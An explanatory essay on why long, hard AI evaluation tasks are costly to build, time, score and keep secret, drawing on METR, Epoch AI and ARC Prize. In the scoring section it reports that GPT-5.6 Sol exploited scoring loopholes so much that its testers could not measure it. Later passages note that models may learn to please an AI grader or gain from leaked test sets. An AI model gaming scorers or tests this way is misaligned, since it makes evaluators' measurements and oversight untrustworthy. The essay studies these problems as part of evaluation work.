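Making a task starts with finding work that models can't do. In early 2024 METR asked the public for help and published its prices. For an idea that it went on to develop, it offered a one-in-ten chance of 200 dollars, worth 20 dollars on average. It paid 200 dollars for a good detailed specification. For a finished and tested task, it paid three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to do the task, plus a bonus if the task filled a gap in its collection. If that person cost 100 dollars an hour, METR would have paid about 7,100 dollars for a task as long as the payments task, or 10,600 with a 50% bonus. METR replaced these terms in March 2024, but they show roughly how small a part of the work the idea is.

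METR wanted tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and some that would take more than 20. It collected hard tasks first because it could easily make simpler versions of them by giving the agent more guidance or part of the solution. Turning an easy task into a good hard one is much harder.

Epoch AI has paid more than this for a single mathematics problem. According to Scientific American, mathematicians who met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write the hardest tier of FrontierMath could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve. FrontierMath also required each problem to be original and to have a definite answer that a program could check and a model was unlikely to guess.

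Choosing tasks because a model failed them can make the model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a task-maker tries a model once on each of 100 tasks that it solves half the time, and keeps the 50 it fails. The same model will solve about 25 of those on its next attempt. Trying the model several times on each task before choosing would largely prevent this, but repeated attempts cost more as tasks get longer.

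METR also asked for tasks that agents fail for different reasons. If agents failed 20 tasks only because they couldn't log in to a website, one small improvement could let them solve all 20. METR wanted difficulty to be spread fairly evenly, too. If a suite had many easy tasks, many very hard ones and few in between, scores would rise quickly, plateau for a long time, then rise quickly again, even if models were improving steadily.

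Once the idea is settled, an expert specifies what the agent has to produce. A small repair may need only a paragraph. The payments task needs 3,000 words because it has rules for matching payments across time zones and through several currency conversions, with many exceptions. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the scoring program accepts only one, a capable agent can fail by choosing the other.

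More detailed instructions make the scoring fairer but leave the agent fewer decisions, which are a large part of an experienced programmer's job. In a list of limitations that Transformer quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended.

A programmer then builds the environment, which is the computer the agent works on, along with the files and software it needs. METR preferred tasks that run on a single virtual machine, a simulated computer that evaluators can reset to the same state before every attempt. Ideally the task doesn't need the live internet, where somebody might post a solution or release software that does the whole job with one command. Giving the agent an offline copy of the documentation instead keeps the difficulty constant.

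Other people are harder to simulate. One of METR's examples of a bad task is a cybercrime exercise with a simulated victim who has to respond to the agent in particular ways. But few real projects last a month without someone asking a colleague a question or changing the plan, so tasks that leave other people out become less realistic as they get longer.

### Proving that somebody can do it

Before using a task, METR required someone other than its author to complete it from the instructions alone. It expected this checking to take a substantial part of the total labour. The tester might find that a file is missing or that the scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its format. Some faults affect only the agent. For example, a website may let the tester in but block the agent's machine as a bot.

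Longer tasks have more places for faults. Suppose each hour of a task adds a 1% chance of a serious fault. An eight-hour task would then have an 8% chance of containing one, a 40-hour task 33% and a 160-hour task 80%. To make month-long tasks of 160 hours as reliable as eight-hour ones, the makers would have to cut the hourly fault rate to a twentieth.

When a tester fails, it may be unclear whether the task or the tester was at fault. On METR's longer tasks, people succeeded in only about half of their attempts. If half of qualified people would fail a sound task, three testers will all fail it one time in eight, so two or three of every 20 such tasks would look impossible. Discarding these would tend to remove the hardest tasks, which the suite most needs.

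### Timing people

Rein and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's HCAST collection, gathered 563 human baselines for 189 tasks, or about three attempts per task. The attempts took more than 1,500 hours in total, averaging under three hours each.

Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours apiece would require 2,400 hours, more than HCAST needed in total. At $150 an hour, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives as METR's assumed rate in a later experiment, the timing alone would cost $360,000.

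Failed attempts raise the cost. If half of the attempts fail and the failures take just as long, three successes per task would cost 720,000 dollars. Paying the task makers three times the cost of the human work, as METR did in 2024, would add 360,000 and bring the total to about 1.1 million. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around 100,000 dollars, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says this shocked many academics in 2024.

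Even with this spending, task lengths are inexact, partly because METR's averages leave out failed attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in 10 and 14 hours, and a third gives up after 20. The geometric mean of the successes is 11.8 hours. The third person would have needed more than 20 hours, and counting that attempt as only 20 hours raises the mean to 14.1. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts in METR's data raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

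ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias in the measured growth rate, which METR's published data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for an average tester. The best models' horizons would then be too low relative to earlier models', and true growth would be faster than measured.

People who already know a field or a piece of code finish much faster, so evaluators also need to time the same kind of person on every task in a suite. For long tasks in obscure fields, it may be hard to find three suitable people with a free month.

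### Scoring the work and closing the loopholes

A short repair usually has only a few correct solutions, but a program that takes 40 hours to write can have a vast number. If its author makes ten independent decisions, each with three good options, there are 59,049 good programs. The scorer has to accept all of them and reject the bad ones.

METR's call for tasks works through an example in which the agent builds a web page for playing an obscure variant of a board game. The rules are a good specification because players have already found most of the ambiguities. But to check whether the page handles every unusual situation, a tester would have to play until each one came up. METR therefore required that the program be able to start from any position, so that a tester can set up each situation directly.

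METR asked for scores between 0 and 1, so that an agent would get credit for part of the work. Task makers also had to supply at least five sample submissions of varying quality. METR preferred automatic scoring, but would choose a person following good marking instructions over an unreliable program. Human marking also takes a lot of time. If reading a 40-hour project takes two hours, marking six attempts at each of 20 tasks takes 240 hours for every model tested.

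A scorer that works for honest attempts can still have loopholes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had tested. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace. Excluding those attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks and left the estimate too uncertain to use.

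Human testers are poor at finding such loopholes because they have little reason to look for them. A model trained to pass automatic checks may find one that its predecessors missed, so a task that worked for years can stop working with the next model. Evaluators therefore have to read each new model's attempts, and longer tasks produce longer records.

### Running and repairing the suite

Testing a model on long tasks can cost about as much as making them. METR let agents spend up to $10,000 per run on computation and running costs in the experiment where it assumed human work cost $150 an hour. At that limit, six runs on each of 20 tasks would cost $1.2 million per model. Many tasks would be far cheaper to run because they don't need expensive machine-learning experiments. Still, METR warns that it may skip some models entirely because its capacity is limited.

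Tasks still need repairs after they are built. By January 2026, less than a year after publishing its first time horizons, METR had revised or dropped 40% of the tasks used to measure them.

A repaired task is in effect a new one, so results from the old version no longer count. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models for the revised suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Repairing a suite may therefore improve the latest measurements but leave evaluators with fewer earlier results to compare them with.

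Replacing the software that runs the tests can also change the results. When METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, it had to run five models on both to see whether the results differed. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this was probably chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on Vivaria.

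### The race against the models

While task-makers do all this, the models keep improving. If the current horizon is H hours, the longest tasks take L hours and the horizon doubles every d months, the models catch up with those tasks after

d × log2(L / H) months.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon quadruples in 7.2 months. If the longest tasks are four times as long as the current horizon, the best model will solve about half of them by then.

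Making the suite uses up part of that time. A 160-hour task takes one person a month, and timing three people on it separately still takes a month. Suppose each task needs two full human runs, one to find faults and another to time it after repairs. The table shows how many months of use remain after the second run, ignoring the time needed to write the specification and build the environment.

| Longest task | Time for two human runs | Use left if the horizon was 16 hours at the start | If it was 64 hours | If it was 160 hours |
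|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 0.4 months | 3.2 months | none | none |
| 64 hours | 0.8 months | 6.4 months | none | none |
| 160 hours | 2 months | 10 months | 2.8 months | none |
| 400 hours | 5 months | 11.7 months | 4.5 months | none |
| 1,000 hours | 12.5 months | 9 months | 1.8 months | none |

Making tasks longer helps only up to a point. Each doubling of length gives 3.6 more months before models catch up, but it also adds more time for the human runs than the previous doubling did. The best length is a little over 400 hours, whatever the horizon at the start. Once the horizon reaches about 150 hours, models will catch up with any task made this way before it is ready. If METR's trend continues, the horizon will reach that level in spring 2027.

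Doing only one human run would double the limit to about 300 hours, which the models would reach 3.6 months later. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, the limit would also rise to about 300 hours, and task-makers would have far more time. A suite is still useful when the models catch up, because the best model still fails half of the longest tasks.

Evaluators can avoid the wait by estimating task lengths, as METR did for 26 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite. They could also divide a project into stages and time different people on each. METR's testers saved their work at intervals, partly so that agents could start from the middle of a task. But adding up the stage times would leave out the time one person would lose to an early mistake that only showed up later. Both methods save months, but they give only an estimate of how long a person would need for the whole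 task.

### Why faults gather among the failures

Even well-known benchmarks contain many faulty items. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, although specialists had written them. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found faults in about 30% of the 731 problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

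The 59.4% fault rate covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and it chose those where faults were most likely. About 82 of them were faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16%, and higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are faulty too. SWE-bench Pro's overall rate of 30% may therefore be worse than Verified's, even though it is lower than 59.4%.

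Some benchmark tasks have faults that cause correct work to be marked wrong. A better model solves more of the sound tasks but none of the faulty ones, so the faulty tasks make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. If 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible to pass because of a fault, every model fails those 50, however many of the other 450 it solves.

| Share of sound tasks solved | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on faulty tasks | Share of failures due to faults |
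|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 315 | 50 | 14% |
| 80% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 53% |
| 98% | 9 | 50 | 85% |

The benchmark is the same in every row, but the failures go from mostly informative to mostly uninformative. An evaluator who studies the last few failures to learn what AI still can't do will mainly find the test makers' mistakes. The makers of a new benchmark face the same problem if they take a large pool of candidate tasks and keep only those that the best model fails.

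Other faults let bad work pass, so they are found among the items that models passed. An audit of failures alone would miss them, and its corrections would tend to raise scores. A fair audit also needs a random sample of the passed items. For problems with a single answer, it is a useful warning sign if several models agree on an answer that differs from the recorded one. The models may all have made the same mistake, though, so someone still has to work through the problem, and few people can do that for the hardest ones.

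### Can models make the tests?

All this labour gives evaluators a reason to hand the job to AI. METR tested part of the idea in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations and METR's researchers judged the results. The staff considered none of them useful, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America.

That result is discouraging, but how discouraging depends on how many designs the staff judged. If they judged ten, finding none useful would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in four. With 50, the rate would very probably be below 6%. It would also help to know how many outside researchers' designs METR's staff would find useful if they didn't know who wrote them. METR's payment of $20 for an idea suggests it never expected most human suggestions to be valuable either.

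Models are also unreliable at building environments for other people's ideas, even though this is closer to ordinary programming. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training or evaluating models, compared with 72% for answering technical questions, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that these rates also depend on which tasks employees choose to give the agents.

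At a 29% success rate, getting 20 working environments would take about 69 attempts. If an expert needs five hours to check each attempt, finding the 20 that work would take about 345 hours. This could still take much less time than building 20 environments by hand, but not if checking a long task properly means doing it from start to finish.

A model also can't supply tasks beyond its own ability if it has to solve each one to prove that it is possible, although those tasks may be beyond a weaker or cheaper model. This limit doesn't apply when a task is easier to set than to solve. For example, a model can plant 20 faults in a large program, record where they are and ask another model to find them. The record serves as the answer key, so nobody has to solve the task first. Such tasks may be useful, but they cover a narrow range of work, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find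 than natural ones.

For now, models seem more useful as assistants to task-makers. They can look for ambiguous instructions, try to cheat the scorer before the real test, and flag answers that look wrong. This saves human experts time, which matters when companies that buy training tasks are competing for the same experts.

### What more money could buy

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* acknowledges that evaluators could spend more on hard tasks or find cleverer ways to make them. But the cost of keeping up with the models rises quickly. If a suite always has 20 tasks and their length grows in step with the models' time horizon, the hours of human work double every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. A suite that costs 1.1 million dollars now would cost 11 million in a year and 110 million in two.

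A large AI company could easily afford the first two of those sums, but even the second could be out of reach for a nonprofit like METR. The current shortage of tasks that take people a week therefore looks mostly like a problem of budgets and organisation, and the reply that money could solve it is largely right. That reply is much weaker for tasks that take several months, because they still take months however much people are paid.

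A cleverer method is to use work people have already done. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the main contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, for a 1% speed-up.

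At that rate, commissioning the whole 33-fold speed-up would take about 5,600 hours of work and cost a laboratory nearly $900,000, while METR got the record for almost nothing. This estimate is rough because METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain and the early improvements were probably easier.

METR used the contest to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. The Decoder reports horizons between zero and 3,300 dollars for the six models tested. This kind of task doesn't saturate the way a pass-or-fail test does, because an agent can keep making the training faster until it reaches some physical limit.

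It has its own drawbacks. The apparent gains of two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be random noise, so measuring small improvements requires repeated and expensive checks. The contest's earlier solutions are public, and future models may train on them. It also tests only one narrow kind of research. Few other fields have kept such a complete record of who improved what and when.

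Task-makers can also keep tasks useful for longer by starting early. In the table above, 400-hour tasks begun when the horizon was 16 hours would stay useful for nearly a year after completion. If the makers started only seven months later, when the horizon would be 64 hours at the recent pace, the same tasks would stay useful for four and a half months. Starting early costs the same, but the makers have to pay for the tasks while the existing suite still seems long enough.

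## Work that no program can score

With more money and an earlier start, evaluators would have longer tasks, but mostly ones that a program can score. Developers train models most on this same kind of task.

This overlap can distort the measured pace of progress as well as its level. Suppose the best models gain 16 points a year on verifiable tasks and 6 on judgement tasks. A suite with nine verifiable tasks for every judgement task would show a gain of 15 points a year, while a suite matched to a job that is half judgement would show 11. If a new training method then doubled the pace on verifiable tasks alone, the gain would rise from 15 to 29 points a year on the mostly verifiable suite, but only from 11 to 19 on the suite matched to the job. Epoch AI is cautious about the acceleration it measured after 2024 because of this risk.

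### When the agent can check its own work

Easy checking also helps an agent during the task. Suppose each of an agent's attempts at a problem has a 10% chance of success. If the agent can recognise a success, it can make 20 independent attempts and submit one that works, which raises its chance to 88%. Otherwise it has to guess which attempt to submit, and its chance stays at 10%. An agent speeding up a program can time the program after every change, but one planning a research project can write 20 plans just as easily and have no similar test to find the best.

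METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 describes agents as exceptionally strong on problems where they could check progress easily and try many approaches, but significantly worse than human experts in judgement and reliability (cited in Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

One researcher looked for the same pattern in METR's own tasks, using data METR provided. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rated it on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent could check its exact score, whether it could recover from mistakes and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared these ratings with how hard each task was for its length. If a model's time-horizon curve predicts 50% success on a task and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is 30 percentage points easier than its length suggests.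 The researcher averaged these gaps over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The researcher named the three most promising properties before running the full analysis. One was whether an agent could keep raising its score by combining known methods, or didn't need to because the task was so straightforward. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Only one of the other properties, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was significant, and it was barely so on one of three measures.

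This result is weak, but the analysis could not test the verifiability bias well because a program scores every task in the suite, so it only compared verifiable tasks with each other. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly predicts how many points they score, because nearly all of them are tall. GPT-5.4 also rated the tasks without seeing model solutions, which makes it hard to tell how much original thinking a task needs. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that familiarity from training and the chance to improve a score step by step explain much of the difference.

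The null result is evidence against explaining everything by a single property. OpenAI's records are also evidence against it, because agents did worst at coding the systems that serve models, even though such code is presumably easier to check than much other research work.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update. This result is hard to interpret without knowing who the people were, how closely they agreed with each other and how far behind the models were.

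METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, or something like it. METR (2026) had used LMCA two months earlier as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Cooper and Oesterheld's team, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, built it to measure reasoning on questions that no experiment or proof can settle. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts followed detailed instructions to rate how good each argument was. A model scores well if its ratings match theirs, so nobody has to know whether the original position is true.

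Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers independently rated some of them, and the experts agreed with each other much more than with the models. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave separate ratings and then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. The agreement makes it unlikely that the models' shortfall reflects only one person's taste, but it could still reflect the shared taste of a small group of researchers who work on similar questions.

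Disagreement between human raters also limits how high any model can score. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgement would score about 85 on LMCA instead of 100, because the human ratings contain noise. In a simple version of this problem, where two equally reliable raters' scores have a correlation of r, someone who knew the true quality of every argument would have a correlation of √r with either rater. If r is 0.72, that person would reach 0.85, while one rater compared with the other would reach only 0.72. A model at 0.78 would be better than a human expert by this measure but still short of the ceiling. "Human performance" can mean either level, so anyone reporting that models fell short of it should say which one they mean.

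LMCA makes up 60% of the team's Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how to choose well. The remaining 20% comes from tests of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, the probability a model gives for two events both happening shouldn't be higher than the probability it gives for either one.

A program can run such consistency checks without knowing the right answers, so they are easy to run. Models generated nearly 14,000 checks, though the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. But consistency is only part of good judgement. A model that answered 50% to every question about probability would pass the check in the example, even though its answers would be uninformative.

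Models are still worse than experts at judging arguments, but they have been improving. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1, on the whole index, where the highest possible score is about 91. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024 with no sign of flattening, and Claude Fable 5 already got 98% of the decision-theory questions right. The team loosely expects LMCA to begin saturating around August 2027.

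### Progress below the bar

Many judgement tasks end in a yes or no, which can hide gradual improvement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that if each generation of models produces research ideas that are better than the previous generation's but still too weak to use, people may feel that nothing has changed.

The table shows how this could happen, assuming that each generation's proposals are better than the last by the same amount. Quality is in standard deviations, the usual spread among one model's proposals.

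| Generation | Average distance below the bar | Proposals that pass | Chance that none of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 88% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 63% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 16% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 31% | under 0.1% |

A reviewer who reads 20 proposals from each generation of models may well find no usable ones from the first three generations, one from the fourth and six from the sixth. These results would look like a long standstill followed by a breakthrough, even though the models improved at a constant rate.

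Something like this may have happened with METR's evaluation-design task. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These graded judgments suggest fast improvement that the yes-or-no result doesn't show. Hong's main result, that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, likewise doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

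Comparing proposals in pairs avoids the problem. Under the assumptions in the table, a reviewer would prefer a second-generation proposal to a first-generation one about 64% of the time. Around 100 comparisons would probably detect that difference, whereas counting acceptable proposals would mean reading roughly 2,500 from each generation. Pairwise comparison still needs informed reviewers, but it takes far less of their time while models are failing. It can't show when a model becomes good enough to use, so evaluators also need an absolute standard.

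### Rebuilding software that already exists

Some evaluators have looked for long, hard tasks that don't need a person to write every detail or read every answer. Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, with two of the institute's benchmark developers, discusses two examples. One is MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that Epoch built with METR.

In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its behavior. The original program serves as both the specification and the answer key. A scorer can give the original and the copy the same input and check that the outputs match, and it can repeat this thousands of times with little effort. Existing programs also come in every size, so evaluators can easily find tasks that would take a person weeks. They still need to estimate how many weeks, since the time the original programmer spent includes deciding what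 the program should do.

That missing decision is the main limitation. MirrorCode tests whether an agent can carry out a large project when the goal is perfectly clear and the agent can compare its work with the original. Agents did better on it than on METR's January suite. METR suggested that this was because MirrorCode's tasks have a precise specification that agents can check their work against, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

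Adding such tasks to a time-horizon suite could make progress look faster than it is. Suppose agents can handle rebuilding tasks four times as long as the other tasks they can handle. If the suite uses ordinary tasks up to 16 hours and rebuilding tasks beyond that, models' time horizons will seem to double two extra times as they move from ordinary tasks to rebuilding tasks. At METR's latest doubling time, that would look like seven months of progress. Evaluators could detect this error by including short rebuilding tasks and plotting a separate trend for them.

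A failure on MirrorCode can still be informative if the scorer records how much of the program's behaviour the copy reproduces, because this distinguishes a copy that matches 95% of the outputs from one that matches 40%. The last few per cent may be obscure behaviour that a customer would never notice, so a strict pass mark could make a very capable agent look weak.

### Problems that nobody has solved

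The other example is FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's collection of unsolved problems from mathematical research. The answers can't have leaked into a model's training data because nobody knows them. Evaluators don't have to pay someone to solve the problems first, and a correct solution would be valuable in itself.

How hard an answer is to check depends on the problem. If the problem is to find an object with certain properties, such as a large set of numbers in which no two add up to a third, a program can test the answer in moments. A specialist has to read a long proof written in ordinary mathematical language. A model can also write the proof in a formal language that a program can check, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

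No one knows how long an unsolved problem would take a person, so solving one can't be converted into hours on METR's scale. If a problem has been open for 40 years, hundreds of mathematicians may have failed to solve it, or three people may have tried it for an afternoon. Results also depend on how much computation the model may use, so a later model allowed ten times as much could solve more problems without being any more capable.

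If every model fails, evaluators learn very little. A model that solves none of 60 problems could still have a success rate of almost 5% on problems of that kind. The result also wouldn't show whether the models were close, or whether anyone could solve the problems with current methods. Solving a previously unsolved problem can be striking evidence that a model has reached a new level, but such problems are a poor way to track progress before then.

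### Repeating research, and asking its authors

Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by using research that people have completed but the agent hasn't seen. They might choose a new method for training language models, published after the agent's training data ends, and ask the agent to reproduce its benefits. Someone has already shown that the task is possible, and a program can measure whether the agent's model performs as well as the published one.

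What such a task measures depends on how much the evaluators tell the agent. If they describe the method in full, the task mostly tests engineering. If they give only the goal, it also tests whether the agent can come up with a good idea, but the scorer must then accept other methods that work equally well. When every agent fails, someone has to read the records to find out whether they lacked the idea, made a mistake in the code or ran out of computation.

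These tests save human labour but use a lot of computation. An attempt that takes 3,000 hours on a specialised AI chip would cost $9,000 at $3 an hour, so six attempts by one model at one task would cost $54,000. The task also loses much of its value once the next generation of models has been trained on the paper.

One way to judge open-ended research is to give agents the question behind an unpublished paper and let the paper's authors assess the results. The authors know the question well and will notice errors that an outsider would miss. But they have already chosen their own approach and may undervalue a different one. They also usually know which work came from an agent.

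Such studies tend to be small because each takes a lot of the authors' time. If agents failed on both of two papers, their true success rate on similar papers could still be as high as 78%. The authors' reasons for rejecting the work would be more useful than the number of failures, particularly if unrelated teams found the same kind of mistake.

### What human judgement costs

The discussions behind LMCA give a rough idea of what careful grading costs. If five people took part for seven and a half hours, they spent a combined 45 minutes or so on each argument. At the $150 an hour METR has assumed for skilled work, that is about $110 per argument. Discussing all 1,461 arguments this way would have cost around $165,000, not counting the time spent writing and rating them.

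Time can be a tighter limit than money when evaluators test a model before its release. METR had 10 business days of access to Opus 5.5. Marking 120 long projects at two hours each would have taken three people the whole period, and they couldn't have started until the agent had finished some of them.

Disagreement among reviewers matters most when good work is rare. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are good, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones. Only 17% of the accepted proposals would be good, and the rest would be reviewer errors. If three such reviewers judged independently and all had to accept a proposal, 77% of the accepted proposals would be good. But the panel would need three times as much labour and would reject nearly half of the good proposals.

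*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* accepts some cheaper compromises as necessary for testing at scale, such as letting another model do the grading or comparing the model's answers with a list that experts made earlier. If experts found ten flaws in a research plan and the model finds six of them, it scores 60%. If it also finds three real flaws that the experts missed, it gets no credit for them, so the method works less well as the model approaches the experts' level. LMCA has the same problem, because a model that judged arguments better than the raters could lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

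### A limit, or the next thing to train

The models' remaining weakness at judgement tasks may reflect a limit of present methods, or developers may just not have trained them on those tasks yet. One argument for a limit is that training is expensive when only experts can score a task, so a model gets far less practice at it. People who hold this view can point to agents' judgement, which is still poor after two years of rapid gains in programming.

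A large AI company could easily pay experts to score this work, at least where they can judge it quickly. If 100,000 scored attempts each needed 45 minutes of expert time, the total would be 75,000 hours, or about $11 million. Finding the experts would be harder, since this is about 37 years of full-time work and few people are qualified to judge work in some of these subjects.

Companies may not need that many human verdicts. Cooper and colleagues gave a model their rating instructions and three arguments that people had already rated, then asked it to rate a new one. Its ratings were fairly accurate. A developer could use such a model to score millions of attempts, turning a judgement task into something close to a training environment. The model in training might then learn what impresses the grader instead of how to argue well, just as agents have learned to exploit scoring programs.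 Developers would need regular human checks to notice this.

The steady rise of the Conceptual Reasoning Index is the best evidence against the view that progress must stop where automatic scoring stops. Either training on verifiable tasks has also improved models' judgement of arguments, or companies have found ways to train that judgement directly. The index can't show that judgement is improving as fast as programming, because a straight line on a scale from 0 to 100 isn't comparable with the doubling of time horizons. METR's longer tasks provide a little more evidence against a hard limit, since agents have to make design decisions and choose experiments even though a program scores the result.

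All this evidence comes from work that an expert can assess within hours. Models will probably keep improving at such work, and their remaining failures look more like the next targets for training than a permanent barrier. The case for a limit is stronger for decisions whose results take a year to appear, such as choosing a research direction. More money can't make those results arrive sooner, and a good choice may fail through bad luck. Experts can give their opinions at once, but a model trained on those opinions would learn to choose what experts expect to work, even when the experts are wrong.

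Delayed results also make it hard to measure whether models are improving at these decisions. Companies release a new generation of models every few months, so they would replace one generation before evaluators learned how well it had chosen its research projects. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

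## Secret test sets and the trade in training tasks

Publishing a hard task lets other researchers check its answer key, repeat the test and report faults, but AI companies may then train their models on it. Keeping the task secret makes such training less likely, but outsiders can't check whether the task is sound or whether its makers scored the answers correctly.

Publishing test tasks and keeping them secret can both cause problems. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a score substantially. A model that can solve 40% of a benchmark scores 52% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of it. Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. They could read only 12 of the 350 problems in the old version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so they had little chance of noticing the errors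 that Epoch later addressed in 42% of the problems. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI, the benchmark's maker, had published the 731 tasks that OpenAI audited.

### How test tasks get into training data

The simplest way for a benchmark to leak into training data is through the web. Companies train models on huge collections of web pages, which may include a benchmark's files, copies of them and forum posts that explain the solutions. A developer can filter out the original files fairly easily, but not every translation or discussion of them. For programming tasks taken from public projects, the answer is usually online before the test exists, because the project's programmers published the fix.

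Testing a model can also reveal the tasks to its developer. The leading commercial models run on servers that their developers or cloud partners control, so an evaluator has to send every question there. A company that stores this traffic has the questions and its model's answers. It doesn't get the official answers, but it could work them out for many puzzles and mathematics problems.

To keep its test tasks from leaking, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, requires companies whose models it tests to agree not to keep any of the data. It accepts that tasks may still leak over time, so it calls this test set "semi-private".

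In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering such terms for its newest models. It began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, overriding existing agreements and allowing no exceptions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, and some other evaluators withheld their private questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Fable 5, then at the top of the ECI, therefore came out without verified ARC-AGI scores. ARC Prize had resumed testing by 24 July, when its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave verified scores for Anthropic's next release. It probably did so because that model was available with "no data retention", which the newsletter's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists among its features.

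A developer can also defeat a secret test set without seeing any of it, by training on enough similar tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple way to do this. The developer has a model invent puzzles in the style of the published ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then repeats the process. After millions of invented puzzles, a secret puzzle will probably resemble one the model has already trained on.

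The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. The model had almost certainly learned from ARC data, but it could have learned the colours from the hundreds of tasks the foundation had published for training. Its remark about colours doesn't show that a secret task leaked, or how much training on ARC data raised its score.

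### What four benchmarks keep secret

Evaluators combine secrecy, contracts and licences in different ways.

| Benchmark | Published | Withheld | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 semi-private, 55 fully private | Agreements not to keep data; new versions |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks | 858 held-out, 276 commercial | Restrictive licences; companies' private code |
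| METR's task suite | Descriptions of many tasks | Most of the tasks | Not publishing the tasks |
| FrontierMath | 12 problems | 326 problems | Limits on what OpenAI may see and do |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. It reserves the fully private set for its competition and shares it with very few partners. ARC-AGI-2 has the same arrangement, with 120 tasks in each withheld set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3's makers also gave its private environments rules that hardly appear in the public ones, so that practising on the public ones would help less.

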